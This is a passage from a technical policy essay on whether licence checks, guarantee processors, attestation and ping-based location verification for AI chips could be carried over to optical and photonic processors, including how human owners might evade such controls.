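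Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the licence check out of firmware and into thousands of small "security blocks" within the accelerator. Each block controls some logic that the chip cannot work without, such as a switch that routes data left or right. Each one also generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that nonce alone. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance $A$:

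$$A_{t+1} = A_t + L\,v_t - u_t, \qquad A_0 = 0$$

Here $L$ is the number of operations that a licence allows, $v_t$ is 1 if a valid licence has just arrived and 0 otherwise, and $u_t$ is the number of operations the block has just permitted. When $A$ reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. $A$ starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie designed the block to stop by default because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room at an unknown address.

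A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Having so many blocks improves security because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic they control. The blocks store only the regulator's public key, which can check licences but not create them, so an attacker would gain nothing useful by extracting it.

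So a licence check needs memory, though not a secret key. The equation for $A$ uses the previous value of $A$, whereas the equation for a neural-network layer, $z = \sigma(Wx)$, uses no past values. An optical core that only evaluates the layer equation cannot determine whether its allowance has run out.

The part that blocks the computation could still be optical. An interferometer sends each beam straight through when its delay difference $\delta$ is 180 degrees and swaps the beams when $\delta$ is 0. A security block could hold an interferometer at the wrong setting, diverting the light to a dead end until a valid licence arrived. But the circuit that controls $\delta$ would still consist of transistors, and it would have to sit close to the interferometer to get the protection that Petrie intends. An optical chip would also have fewer places to put such blocks. A standard 64-channel mesh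 has 2,016 interferometers, about a fifth of the number of blocks in Petrie's calculation.

Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in it and gives the regulator a copy. To approve a licence, the regulator has to supply 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. About a hundred licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would know about half of any new selection and have to guess the other 25 bits. That takes roughly $2^{25}$, or 34 million, attempts, which would take about a year at one attempt per second.

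This design needs much less logic than a signature check, because the block only has to choose bits at random and compare them. It would suit a simple optical computer better than Petrie's main design, though somebody would still have to build permanent optical memory that the owner could not read or rewrite.

A fixed diffractive layer is the extreme case. It computes whenever suitable light enters it, much as a lens focuses whenever light passes through. The layer draws no power, so a regulator could not disable it by cutting off its supply, and an owner could replace the laser and camera without touching it. The regulator would have to block the light or remove the layer.

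The failure of built-in mechanisms matters less for training, because developers could not use a layer with permanent weights to train new models as they would use a GPU. The greater danger is a harmful model already built into such a layer. Letting a licence lapse would not stop it, so regulators would have to control who made it and who received it.

### What the mechanisms need

The designs differ, but they draw on the same small set of functions:

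| Function | What needs it | Closest thing in a typical optical core |
|---|---|---|
| Secret that the owner cannot read | Attestation, signed meter readings, some off-switches | Weights, which the user can often measure |
| Exact digital logic | Making and checking signatures | Analog arithmetic with small errors |
| Random numbers | One-time challenges for off-switches | Noise in the light, which needs a detector to become bits |
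| Memory that use changes | Meters, licences, off-switches | None |
| Clock | Licences that count cycles | None, since the modulators set the pace |
| Firmware | Attestation, firmware licensing | None, since settings come from the controller |

Randomness is the exception, because the number of photons that reach a detector varies unpredictably and an engineer could use that variation to generate nonces. The rest of the table supports the view that these mechanisms would fail inside the core.

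A fully optical computer complicates this, because it would not be limited to analog arithmetic. Kissner and colleagues' processor is digital, and a larger version with enough memory could in principle check signatures and count operations in light. That is a distant prospect, because the current version handles 2 bits, while common digital signatures involve numbers hundreds of bits long. Still, a fully optical computer could eventually be better able to include these mechanisms than an analog core, even though it would have less electronics.

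### The core is only part of the machine

An optical core cannot sign a report, but the electronics around an all-optical inference processor could store the key, check the firmware and produce the signature. The H100 already divides the work this way. Its arithmetic units multiply matrices and cannot sign a report, so separate circuits perform these security functions. Nvidia's product documents, which Petrie quotes, describe a dedicated component that checks the H100's firmware before the GPU may start. O'Gara and colleagues' definition of hardware-enabled mechanisms is broad enough to include such parts, since it already covers network cards and switches.

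Security functions could be easier to separate from the arithmetic in an optical processor than in a GPU. On a GPU, the two usually share a piece of silicon, so a buyer cannot get the arithmetic units without the security circuits. An optical core could be a separate part that works equally well with another controller. The security functions would still exist, but the owner might be able to use the core without them. This is a better reason for concern than the absence of transistors in the core, and it depends on how manufacturers package the machine.

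O'Gara and colleagues distinguish measures that make tampering more expensive from measures that only make it evident to an inspector. Petrie's blocks offer the first kind, partly because the transistors are so small and so close to the logic they control. Optical waveguides could not offer the same protection because they have to fit the wavelength of the light, which makes them much larger. But a seal that shows whether someone has opened the case would work on either kind of machine. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than to be unbreakable. If Ansari is right, a shift to optical processors would weaken protection against tampering less than a comparison with Petrie's design suggests.

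### What electronic chips lack too

Many of the mechanisms that optical cores could not contain do not yet exist on electronic chips either. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most of the verification methods they examined first needed years of research. Petrie was more optimistic about firmware licensing in 2024, and roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as a research project.

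The one commercial precedent is Intel's On Demand programme, which sold server processors with some features locked and let customers pay to unlock them. Intel's documentation describes a "meter certificate" that a remote party could verify, so signed metering is possible on an ordinary digital chip. But according to 3DTested's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, Intel has since removed most of the On Demand documents from its website and apparently abandoned the programme. On Demand was also easier to secure than an AI licence would be, because a customer who broke the lock would have gained only a few extra features, while a developer who broke an AI licence might gain the use of thousands of accelerators.

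Even attestation, which does work, would face a harder test in governance. Nvidia designed it to protect a tenant's data from the company that hosts the GPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside its scope. A regulator has to worry about an owner who possesses the chip, has years to study it and might have a government's resources. Outsiders also find the system hard to assess. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relied on experiments and informed speculation where Nvidia had not published the details.

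Optical processors would therefore do the most immediate damage to attestation, because it is the only one of these mechanisms that already works at scale. They would also make the performance counters useless, though these were never reliable evidence. Secure meters, licences and off-switches would be lost only as future options. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready, and inspectors can enter a building full of optical processors as easily as one full of GPUs.

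Designers also have some freedom because so little exists yet. O'Gara and colleagues advise against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips. Petrie's embedded blocks would be the hardest to transfer to an optical processor, because their security comes from being mixed in with an accelerator's own transistors. The licence format and the regulator's signing system would transfer easily, since they do not depend on how the accelerator multiplies. A regulator could introduce both for electronic chips and keep using them with optical ones, provided a trustworthy part of the new machine could read a licence and stop the computation.

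## The view that the surrounding electronics could carry the mechanisms

The interface electronics around an optical core usually include the memory, clocks and digital logic needed to read a licence, which the core itself cannot do. If regulators could make one of these parts trustworthy, and make the core useless without it, they could keep most of the mechanisms that researchers have designed for GPUs. Engineers know roughly how to build the trustworthy part, but tying the core to it is harder.

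### What the electronics do

PACE, an accelerator from Lightelligence, has an optical core that multiplies 64 numbers at a time by a 64-by-64 matrix. According to the company's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, the numbers start in memory on an electronic chip. Tiny metal contacts carry the signals to the modulators on the photonic chip and bring the results back from the photodetectors.

The electronics then compare each number with a threshold and send a new list through the optical circuit, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025). PACE repeats this every few nanoseconds until the answer settles, so every intermediate result passes through electronic circuits. The electronic chip contains the logic, memory and control functions, according to *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow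 latency* (Hua, Divita and Yu, 2025).

The electronics also keep the core accurate. PACE uses lookup tables to find the right voltage for each number and a thermoelectric cooler to regulate the temperature (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*). It can also adjust the laser power and the amplifiers to deliberately add noise, which helps it search for solutions. Anyone who controlled these settings could corrupt the core's answers or stop it altogether.

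Lightmatter's processor, Envise, contains even more electronics. Lightmatter counts 50 billion transistors and 1 million photonic components in a package of six chips, or 50,000 transistors for each photonic component. Four of the chips hold optical cores, and the control logic uses a 12-nanometre electronic process. The package draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Up to eight Envise processors share a server with two Intel Xeon host processors.

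The German company Q.ANT unveiled the newest commercial example, the NPU Gen 2+, in November 2026. It plugs into standard servers through PCIe, the usual connection for accelerator cards. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* reports that Q.ANT paired it with an AMD GPU to run a language model, with an optical Fourier transform replacing an attention layer. Q.ANT plans to sell systems containing the processor in the second half of 2027.

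Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, say that industry has largely settled on hybrids of this kind. The optical processors that companies are most likely to sell soon therefore have plenty of electronics that could hold a meter or a licence check. An all-optical inference processor would have less, because it doesn't convert signals from light to electricity and back between layers, but it would still have electronics at its edges.

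### A guarantee processor on the data path

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed a design that could use this room, although they wrote it for electronic accelerators. The design, known as FlexHEG, aims to let rival states verify an agreement about AI without trusting each other or revealing how their models work. It has five main steps:

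1. The manufacturer seals the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor inside an enclosure that detects tampering. A conductive mesh in the walls, for example, changes its electrical resistance if somebody drills through it.
2. All data and instructions that enter or leave the accelerator pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read and use to block traffic.
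3. The guarantee processor applies the agreed rules, such as a limit on the total operations in a training run. It can sign a statement that a run stayed under the limit without disclosing the exact number.
4. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them. It can stop an accelerator that goes too long, perhaps three months, without an update. Owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, so that nobody could use updates to impose ever tighter restrictions.
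5. If somebody breaches the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the tamper response should be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The interlock makes the design promising for optics. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it can treat the accelerator as a black box, which matters to them because chip designers keep their designs secret. An interlock that does not depend on the accelerator's internal design should work whether the accelerator multiplies with transistors or light waves.

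Petrie and Aarne also suggest building the interlock into a server's network card, which a data centre can replace without changing the accelerator. This version would need very little adaptation for a machine like Q.ANT's. But a network card directly monitors only traffic between servers, so it could miss work that an optical processor did within one server unless the card could also read that server's memory.

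The enclosure is a weak point. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, though nobody knows what it would cost per device. Cooling is also difficult, since an enclosure for Nvidia's B200 has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. Envise, at about 80 watts, would be much easier to enclose, although its enclosure might have to keep the optical core at a steadier temperature than a GPU needs.

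### How it could work in an all-optical processor

The UK research agency ARIA, which commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report, also plans to deploy optical inference hardware from Lumai, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. But nobody has published a FlexHEG design for an optical processor, so the following example is inferred from how the two technologies work.

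One example is a processor with 64 channels, ten all-optical layers, adjustable weights and one optical input-output cycle per nanosecond. The manufacturer would seal the whole light path in the enclosure, from the laser to the photodetectors, together with the converters, the weight memory and the guarantee processor. Only electrical data, power and coolant would cross the enclosure wall. If the light came through a fibre from a laser outside, the guarantee processor could not switch the laser off, and the fibre would give an attacker a way into the core.

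To run a model, the owner would send its weights to the interlock. The guarantee processor would check the licence and compute a hash of the weights, a short number that changes if any weight does. It could record this hash or compare it with a list of approved models. It would then release the weights to the circuits that set the interferometers, and turn on the laser. Inputs to the modulators and the outputs coming back would both pass through the interlock. When the licence ran out, the guarantee processor would cut power to the laser.

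The guarantee processor would see less than it would in a hybrid machine:

| Information | Visible in a hybrid processor | Visible in an all-optical inference processor | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the network | Yes | Yes | Counting uses and checking results |
| Weight updates | Yes | Yes | Identifying the model |
| Laser-on time | Yes | Yes | Enforcing time-limited licences |
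| Values between layers | Yes | No | Following the calculation step by step |
| Weights fixed in the material | No | No | Identifying the model |

The guarantee processor could still check some of the core's work without access to the values between layers. It would have the inputs and the weights, so it could redo some calculations digitally and compare its results with the core's. Petrie and Aarne propose similar spot checks for accelerators that nobody fully trusts. One pass through the example processor takes $10 \times 64^2 = 40{,}960$ multiply-accumulate operations. Checking one pass in a million, at a billion passes per second, would take about 41 million operations per second, which even a small digital processor can manage.

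Noise would make these checks less precise. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs that fits in a standard server rack. Its average error was about 19% for a single matrix multiplication and 11% after averaging four readings, so one comparison would be weak evidence. But most of the error was random, and more averaging reduced it to about 3%, so repeated checks could probably expose a core that was running a different model.

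Weights fixed in a patterned surface are a more serious gap because the model would never pass through the interlock. The guarantee processor could send test inputs and compare the outputs with an approved model's. This would probably catch a completely different model, but not a version of the approved model with a few deliberate changes that affect only rare inputs. An inspector would have to check the surface before the manufacturer sealed it in.

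### Tying the core to the guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is useless if the owner can remove the optical core and run it with other electronics. Petrie and colleagues recognise this problem even for GPUs. If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, somebody could intercept accelerators before the manufacturer adds it. They suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator works only with its own guarantee processor, but they list how to do this as an open research question. An optical core could not be paired this way because it has neither a key nor digital logic.

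Packaging could make the control electronics hard to replace. In PACE, the electronic chip sits directly against the photonic chip, so the control signals start micrometres from the components they drive. To replace the electronic chip, an attacker would have to separate the two without damaging the photonic one, then build a substitute that matched the contacts for more than 16,000 photonic components. If the manufacturer put the guarantee processor on the electronic chip, the photonic core would be almost as hard to free from its control as the arithmetic units of a GPU. This would not work for laboratory systems such as LightGen, whose light passes through separate parts that a researcher can rearrange.

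Calibration data might provide a second way to tie the optical processor to the electronics around it. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that derives a secret key from the electrical properties of its walls, so cutting into the walls destroys the key. The device could use that key to decrypt something it needs to run, such as its firmware or tuning settings. They doubt this would stop a sophisticated attacker, because one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every accelerator of that type.

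The encrypted data for an optical core could be its calibration table. Meyer and colleagues had to measure how each modulator responded to voltage, and correct for interference between channels, before their processor gave accurate results. These measurements differ from one core to the next, so a leaked table would unlock only one core. But an attacker who had the core could repeat the measurements. Encrypting the table would therefore add work for each stolen core, and automated calibration could make that work quite small.

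A guarantee processor could also check the core's optical fingerprint, the pattern of its manufacturing flaws, before turning on the laser. This would stop an owner from putting an unapproved core into an approved enclosure, but a core removed from an approved enclosure would still work elsewhere.

Destroying the core is the most direct way to prevent that. One of Petrie and Aarne's methods for GPUs relies on thousands of tiny electrical links throughout the chip, so it would not work in the same way on a photonic chip without transistors. Their other methods would transfer more easily. A charged capacitor could burn out the heaters and photodetectors, and a small amount of nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat, could melt the core. A passive diffractive surface has no circuits to burn out, so only something like nanothermite would work on it.

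None of these methods would protect cores diverted before the manufacturer sealed them, so regulators would need to count cores from the moment a factory made them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that stockpiles of accelerators without guarantee processors could undermine an agreement. There are already huge numbers of such GPUs but very few optical processors large enough to matter, so regulators would at least be starting the count early.

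### Whether monitoring would cost the speed

Developers would choose optical processors for their speed and efficiency, and would object to checks that took these away. Encryption would probably need the most computation of the routine tasks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would use about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%.

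The same estimate works for an optical processor with $N$ channels and $L$ layers. If each number takes up one byte, every pass moves $2N$ bytes in and out, and performs $2LN^2$ operations, counting each multiplication and each addition. The ratio of encryption to useful arithmetic is

$$\frac{75 \times 2N}{2LN^2} = \frac{75}{LN}$$

For one layer of 64 channels, this ratio is about 1.2, so the electronics would do more work encrypting the data than the light would do computing with it. For ten layers, the ratio falls to about 0.12, and it would fall further in a wider or deeper processor. Encryption therefore takes less work, relative to the computation, in an all-optical processor than in a hybrid one that encrypts its data at every layer.

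A hybrid processor doesn't have to encrypt data moving between layers if its memory is inside the enclosure, where FlexHEG keeps the accelerator's memory. Weights would cross the enclosure's wall only when the owner loaded a new model, as long as the memory could hold them all.

The amount of data is also manageable. The example processor would move 128 billion bytes per second, about a seventh of what an H100 sends over its links to other GPUs. Its electronics would have to handle those data even without a guarantee processor. Meyer and colleagues used an off-the-shelf board that writes inputs at 4 billion samples per second and reads outputs at 2 billion. They found that converters and amplifiers used most of the energy, so monitoring would add to the energy use that already limits these machines. Reloading all the weights took 62 milliseconds, which would leave plenty of time to hash them.

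Delay is harder to avoid, because light crosses the MIT chip in less than half a cycle of a 1-gigahertz digital clock. Inspecting every input first would therefore make the processor noticeably slower. Encryption need not cause much of the delay, because the method Petrie and Aarne consider can do most of its work before the data arrive. The guarantee processor could also inspect a copy of each input while the optical processor worked on the original, and switch off the laser if it found a violation.

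Checking afterwards would be enough to enforce a licence or a limit on total use. If the guarantee processor took a millisecond to react, a machine that does a billion passes a second would complete a million extra passes, which is negligible at that rate. To enforce a rule against particular outputs, the guarantee processor would have to hold each output until it had checked it, because otherwise the owner might already have the forbidden answer. The user would lose some of the speed as a result.

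### Whether generic parts would let owners avoid it

Small optical processors can run on electronics that anyone can buy. The equipment in *Broadband physical layer cognitive radio with an integrated photonic processor* used an Arduino, a cheap controller board popular with hobbyists, and standard current sources from Analog Devices to set the weights. A single USB cable supplied the power and carried the weights. Many firms make such parts for many kinds of products, so regulators could not realistically put a guarantee processor in each one.

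Regulators could instead ban the sale of any optical core above a certain size unless it is sealed in an enclosure with a guarantee processor. The enclosure could then contain generic converters and laser drivers, with the interlock controlling what reached them. Only the guarantee processor, among the electronic parts, would need close supervision during manufacture.

Aarne and Petrie suggest supervising its production with inspectors in the factory, independent testing and detailed examination of a random sample. If inspectors examine a share $p$ of the devices and $n$ of them are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is

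$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one device in a thousand is examined and a thousand are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is about 63%. If two rival blocs didn't trust a common design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the accelerator would run only when both processors authorized it. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the security hardware's share of the total cost from about 5% to 10%, which they consider tolerable.

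Large hybrid processors are also somewhat easier to regulate because their control electronics are hard to replace. An Arduino cannot control a million photonic components at high speed, so a developer who stole a core like Envise's would have to design and manufacture a suitable control chip. An all-optical inference processor offers less of this protection because more of the calculation takes place between the electronic input and output. In the extreme case, a diffractive core with fixed weights needs so few electronics around it that the core is the only part regulators could hope to control.

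### Machines that do not need electronics

The case for moving the mechanisms depends on the machine needing some electronics. The owner of a hybrid or all-optical inference processor can replace its converters and laser drivers but cannot run it without them, so a guarantee processor can control something the owner needs.

A fully optical computer would remove that dependence. Programs and data could arrive through an optical fibre, stay in optical memory, and leave as light. Such memory is still at an early stage. UW–Madison College of Engineering's *New type of memory is key in the future of optical computing* describes an optical counterpart to the fast memory in ordinary processors. It ran at 20 gigahertz in simulation, compared with two or three gigahertz for electronic memory, but its size is a major drawback. Even this memory contains photodiodes, which convert some of its light into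 electric current.

If engineers solved these problems, a regulator could still require an electronic checkpoint on the incoming fibre. But the computer would work without it, and an owner who unplugged the checkpoint would lose nothing.

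## Could an optical processor be identified and located?

A location check needs much less from a processor than a meter or a licence does. Some part of the machine has to answer a message quickly, in a way that nobody can forge, however the machine multiplies its matrices. The US government is interested in such checks because of smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Identity is the harder problem with optical processors, because a regulator has to know that the part that answers is still attached to the part that computes.

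### Timing a signed reply

The leading method is delay-based location verification, which many writers call ping-based. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, describes a system that works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, as part of the root of trust that also signs attestation reports. The verifier gets the matching public key.
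2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the holder of that key, and notes how long the exchange took.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.
6. Other landmarks do the same. Each one gives a circle on the map, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

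Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark in kilometres is at most

$$d_{max} = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can hold a reply back, but cannot make it travel faster than light. Holding it back only makes the circle bigger, and a regulator who wants proof that a chip is outside a certain country can treat a slow reply as a failed check.

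IAPS works through an example with real network measurements. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and almost certainly not in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove the chip was in China.

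The result depends on the speed that the regulator assumes. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a well-equipped smuggler could send signals faster than fibre allows. If the regulator used the higher speed to be safe, the distance limit for the Tokyo chip would grow to 1,400 kilometres. The check could not rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the honest company would fail. IAPS expects such failures to be common at the higher speed, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would prevent this failure.

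Location checks based on reply delays have the most difficulty with short distances across a border. A chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, could be about 100 kilometres away in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and a slightly delayed reply would fit either city. The owner could also lease dark fibre, a private line without the delays of ordinary internet traffic, for between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre can't exceed the physical limit on signal speed, but it can defeat a system that draws smaller circles by assuming typical internet delays.

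The system would be cheap. IAPS estimates that export controls would need several dozen landmark servers at most, and that these would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both ranges, 36 servers would cost $810,000 over three years. More precise location would need more servers, though AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

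### How it compares with other ways of finding a chip

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared five categories of methods. An inspector can visit the chip, or the owner can mail it in for inspection or show it on video. A company can track its chips with inventory software. The fifth category, geolocation, covers satellite positioning, clues from the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings.

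The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, is insecure because its signals can be faked. IAPS cites researchers who faked GPS signals with equipment that cost about $200. Satellite signals also may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

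The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise nevertheless says that pings have "serious limitations", recommends inspections as a supplement, and says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter. The team also assumed that the chips can respond to a ping. If an optical processor couldn't, physical inspection would be the only one of the five categories left.

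A chip in a crate cannot respond to a ping. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. US authorities have tried to fill this gap by hiding tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker would work equally well in a shipment of optical processors, but it tracks the packaging rather than the chip.

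Some critics oppose chip tracking altogether. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that it isn't feasible at scale, would create new targets for hackers, and would impose costs on honest American firms while smugglers evaded it. Hoefer also says that owners could easily send pings through proxy networks. This last objection is weak against the method above, because a detour adds delay and a proxy does not have the key.

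The objection is stronger against systems in which the chip works out its own location. An engineer at the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data centre could impersonate the servers that such a chip contacts. The chip would then register a server on another continent as being 5 milliseconds away. The remedy is for the servers to prove their identity too.

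Hoefer's point about context is harder to answer, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Nvidia's objection is about trust, and it says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill, which would require location checks, doesn't require anything that could disable a chip. None of these arguments depends on how a chip computes, so they would apply equally to optical processors.

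### A ping locates the key

Computing in picoseconds would make no practical difference to the timing. Light in a fibre travels only about 9 centimetres in the time an input takes to cross the MIT chip. The delay from the circuit that signs the reply matters much more, because each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. That circuit can be an ordinary digital part next to the optical core. A hybrid or all-optical inference processor with such a part and a network connection could answer a ping as well as a GPU does.

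The regulator, though, learns only where the key is. This is nearly the same as knowing where a GPU is, because Nvidia's key is on the same piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. James Petrie, whose off-switch designs appeared earlier, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel (2026) are less confident, and warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might extract the key and put it in a decoy. The decoy would then answer from the permitted building while the GPU ran somewhere else.

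Evading the location check might take less skill if the optical processor is on a plug-in card. If the key is in the card's electronics, the owner could detach the optical core, ship it abroad and leave the card behind to answer pings. The core would need new electronics at its destination, which would be easy to find for a small core but not for one like PACE. The reliability of the location check therefore depends on how hard it is to separate the key from the core.

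A sealed enclosure containing a security module would provide that tie. Scher and Thiergart think that once such a secure processor existed, adding location checks would probably take less than a year. They also note that location would matter less if the processor were secure enough for regulators to rely on it to enforce their rules anywhere.

Mark Tehranipoor, of the University of Florida and the company Caspia Technologies, also told Semiconductor Engineering about a system in which installed machines keep pinging one another to detect whether one has been taken away. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group. For optical processors this has the same weakness as a long-distance ping, because a card whose core had been removed would still reply to its neighbours.

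### Fingerprints from manufacturing flaws

No two chips are quite identical, and Tee and Happel want to identify a chip by differences that nobody can copy into a decoy. In their test, the many small processors in a GPU race to add 1 to a shared counter, over and over. The order in which they reach the counter varies from one GPU to the next. The regulator sends a random seed that changes the conditions of the race, so the owner cannot reuse an old result.

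They ran the test ten times on each of 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two different seeds. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The sample is small, and nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable over a GPU's lifetime or at different temperatures.

The bigger difficulty is that a run takes about 2.9 seconds. A cheat who made the test run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the GPU 2,900 kilometres further away without its reply arriving late. To address this, Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests so that a cheat could not prepare for all of them.

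A test of this kind is a physical unclonable function. It takes a challenge and gives a response that depends on tiny manufacturing differences, which not even the manufacturer can reproduce. The first well-known example, from 2002, was optical. Researchers shone a laser through a small block of epoxy filled with glass beads, photographed the resulting speckled pattern, and reduced it to 2,400 bits. Patterns from different blocks differed in about half their bits, while two readings of the same block differed in about a quarter. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide in a block changed 46% of the bits.

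The block had no power supply, memory or circuitry, and a patterned diffractive layer has none of these either. So the kind of optical core least able to store a key could still have a fingerprint.

Programmable optical processors have fingerprints too, because their interferometers always differ slightly from the design. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on two commercial chips of the same design, each with 72 interferometers in a honeycomb mesh. A challenge sets most of a chip's phase shifters to random values. Light then enters through one port, and detectors measure how much leaves through each of 27 others.

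The team repeated this at 168 slightly different wavelengths and averaged the results in groups of four, giving 42 readings per port. Each bit records whether one reading was higher than the next, so each port gives 41 bits and each challenge gives $27 \times 41 = 1{,}107$ bits across the 27 ports.

At first, most of the light left through ports near the one where it entered, and too little reached the distant ports for a reliable reading. The team solved this without new hardware by changing the settings of 8 to 12 of the interferometers to send the light to the middle of the mesh first.

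Repeated readings of one chip differed in 4.9% of the bits on average and 22.1% at worst. The two chips' responses to the same challenge differed in 50.0% of the bits on average and never in less than 43.0%. Any cut-off between 22.1% and 43.0% would have distinguished the chips in every case. The result is excellent, but it comes from two chips, and a regulator might have to tell hundreds of thousands apart.

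The researchers also tried to make one chip imitate the other, using a simpler 26-bit version of the test. They measured the differences between the two chips' built-in delays and fully corrected for them. The responses still differed in 29.1% of the bits, down from 44.5% without the correction. The rest of the difference came from other flaws, including the sensitivity of the photodetectors. Replacing the detectors would therefore probably change the fingerprint. This would help a regulator catch an owner who had moved the core to new electronics, but an honest repair could change the fingerprint too.

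Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions*, derived an optical chip's fingerprint from useful work. The chip and a digital filter together cleaned up a data signal that had travelled through 25 kilometres of fibre. The filter's trained weights depended on the flaws in the chip, so they could serve as the fingerprint. One configuration of the system had an equal error rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, meaning that it wrongly accepts an impostor once in five million attempts and wrongly rejects the real device at the same rate.

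Whether this is good enough depends on how a regulator uses it. To check a processor that claims to be a particular one on the register, the regulator makes a single comparison, and the risk of error is negligible. To identify an unknown processor, the regulator has to compare it with every entry. With a million entries, the expected number of false matches is

$$10^6 \times 2 \times 10^{-7} = 0.2$$

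or about one for every five processors, though a second challenge would remove most of them. The error rate is itself an estimate, which Sarantoglou and colleagues got by fitting curves to measurements of one commercial chip under different settings.

### Reading a fingerprint from a distance

An inspector can read an optical fingerprint with a trusted laser and detectors, but a remote regulator has to rely on the owner's equipment and receives only a string of bits over the network. The regulator can prevent the owner from replaying old answers by recording many challenges and responses before the sale and using each pair once, but the owner may still be able to calculate the answers to new challenges.

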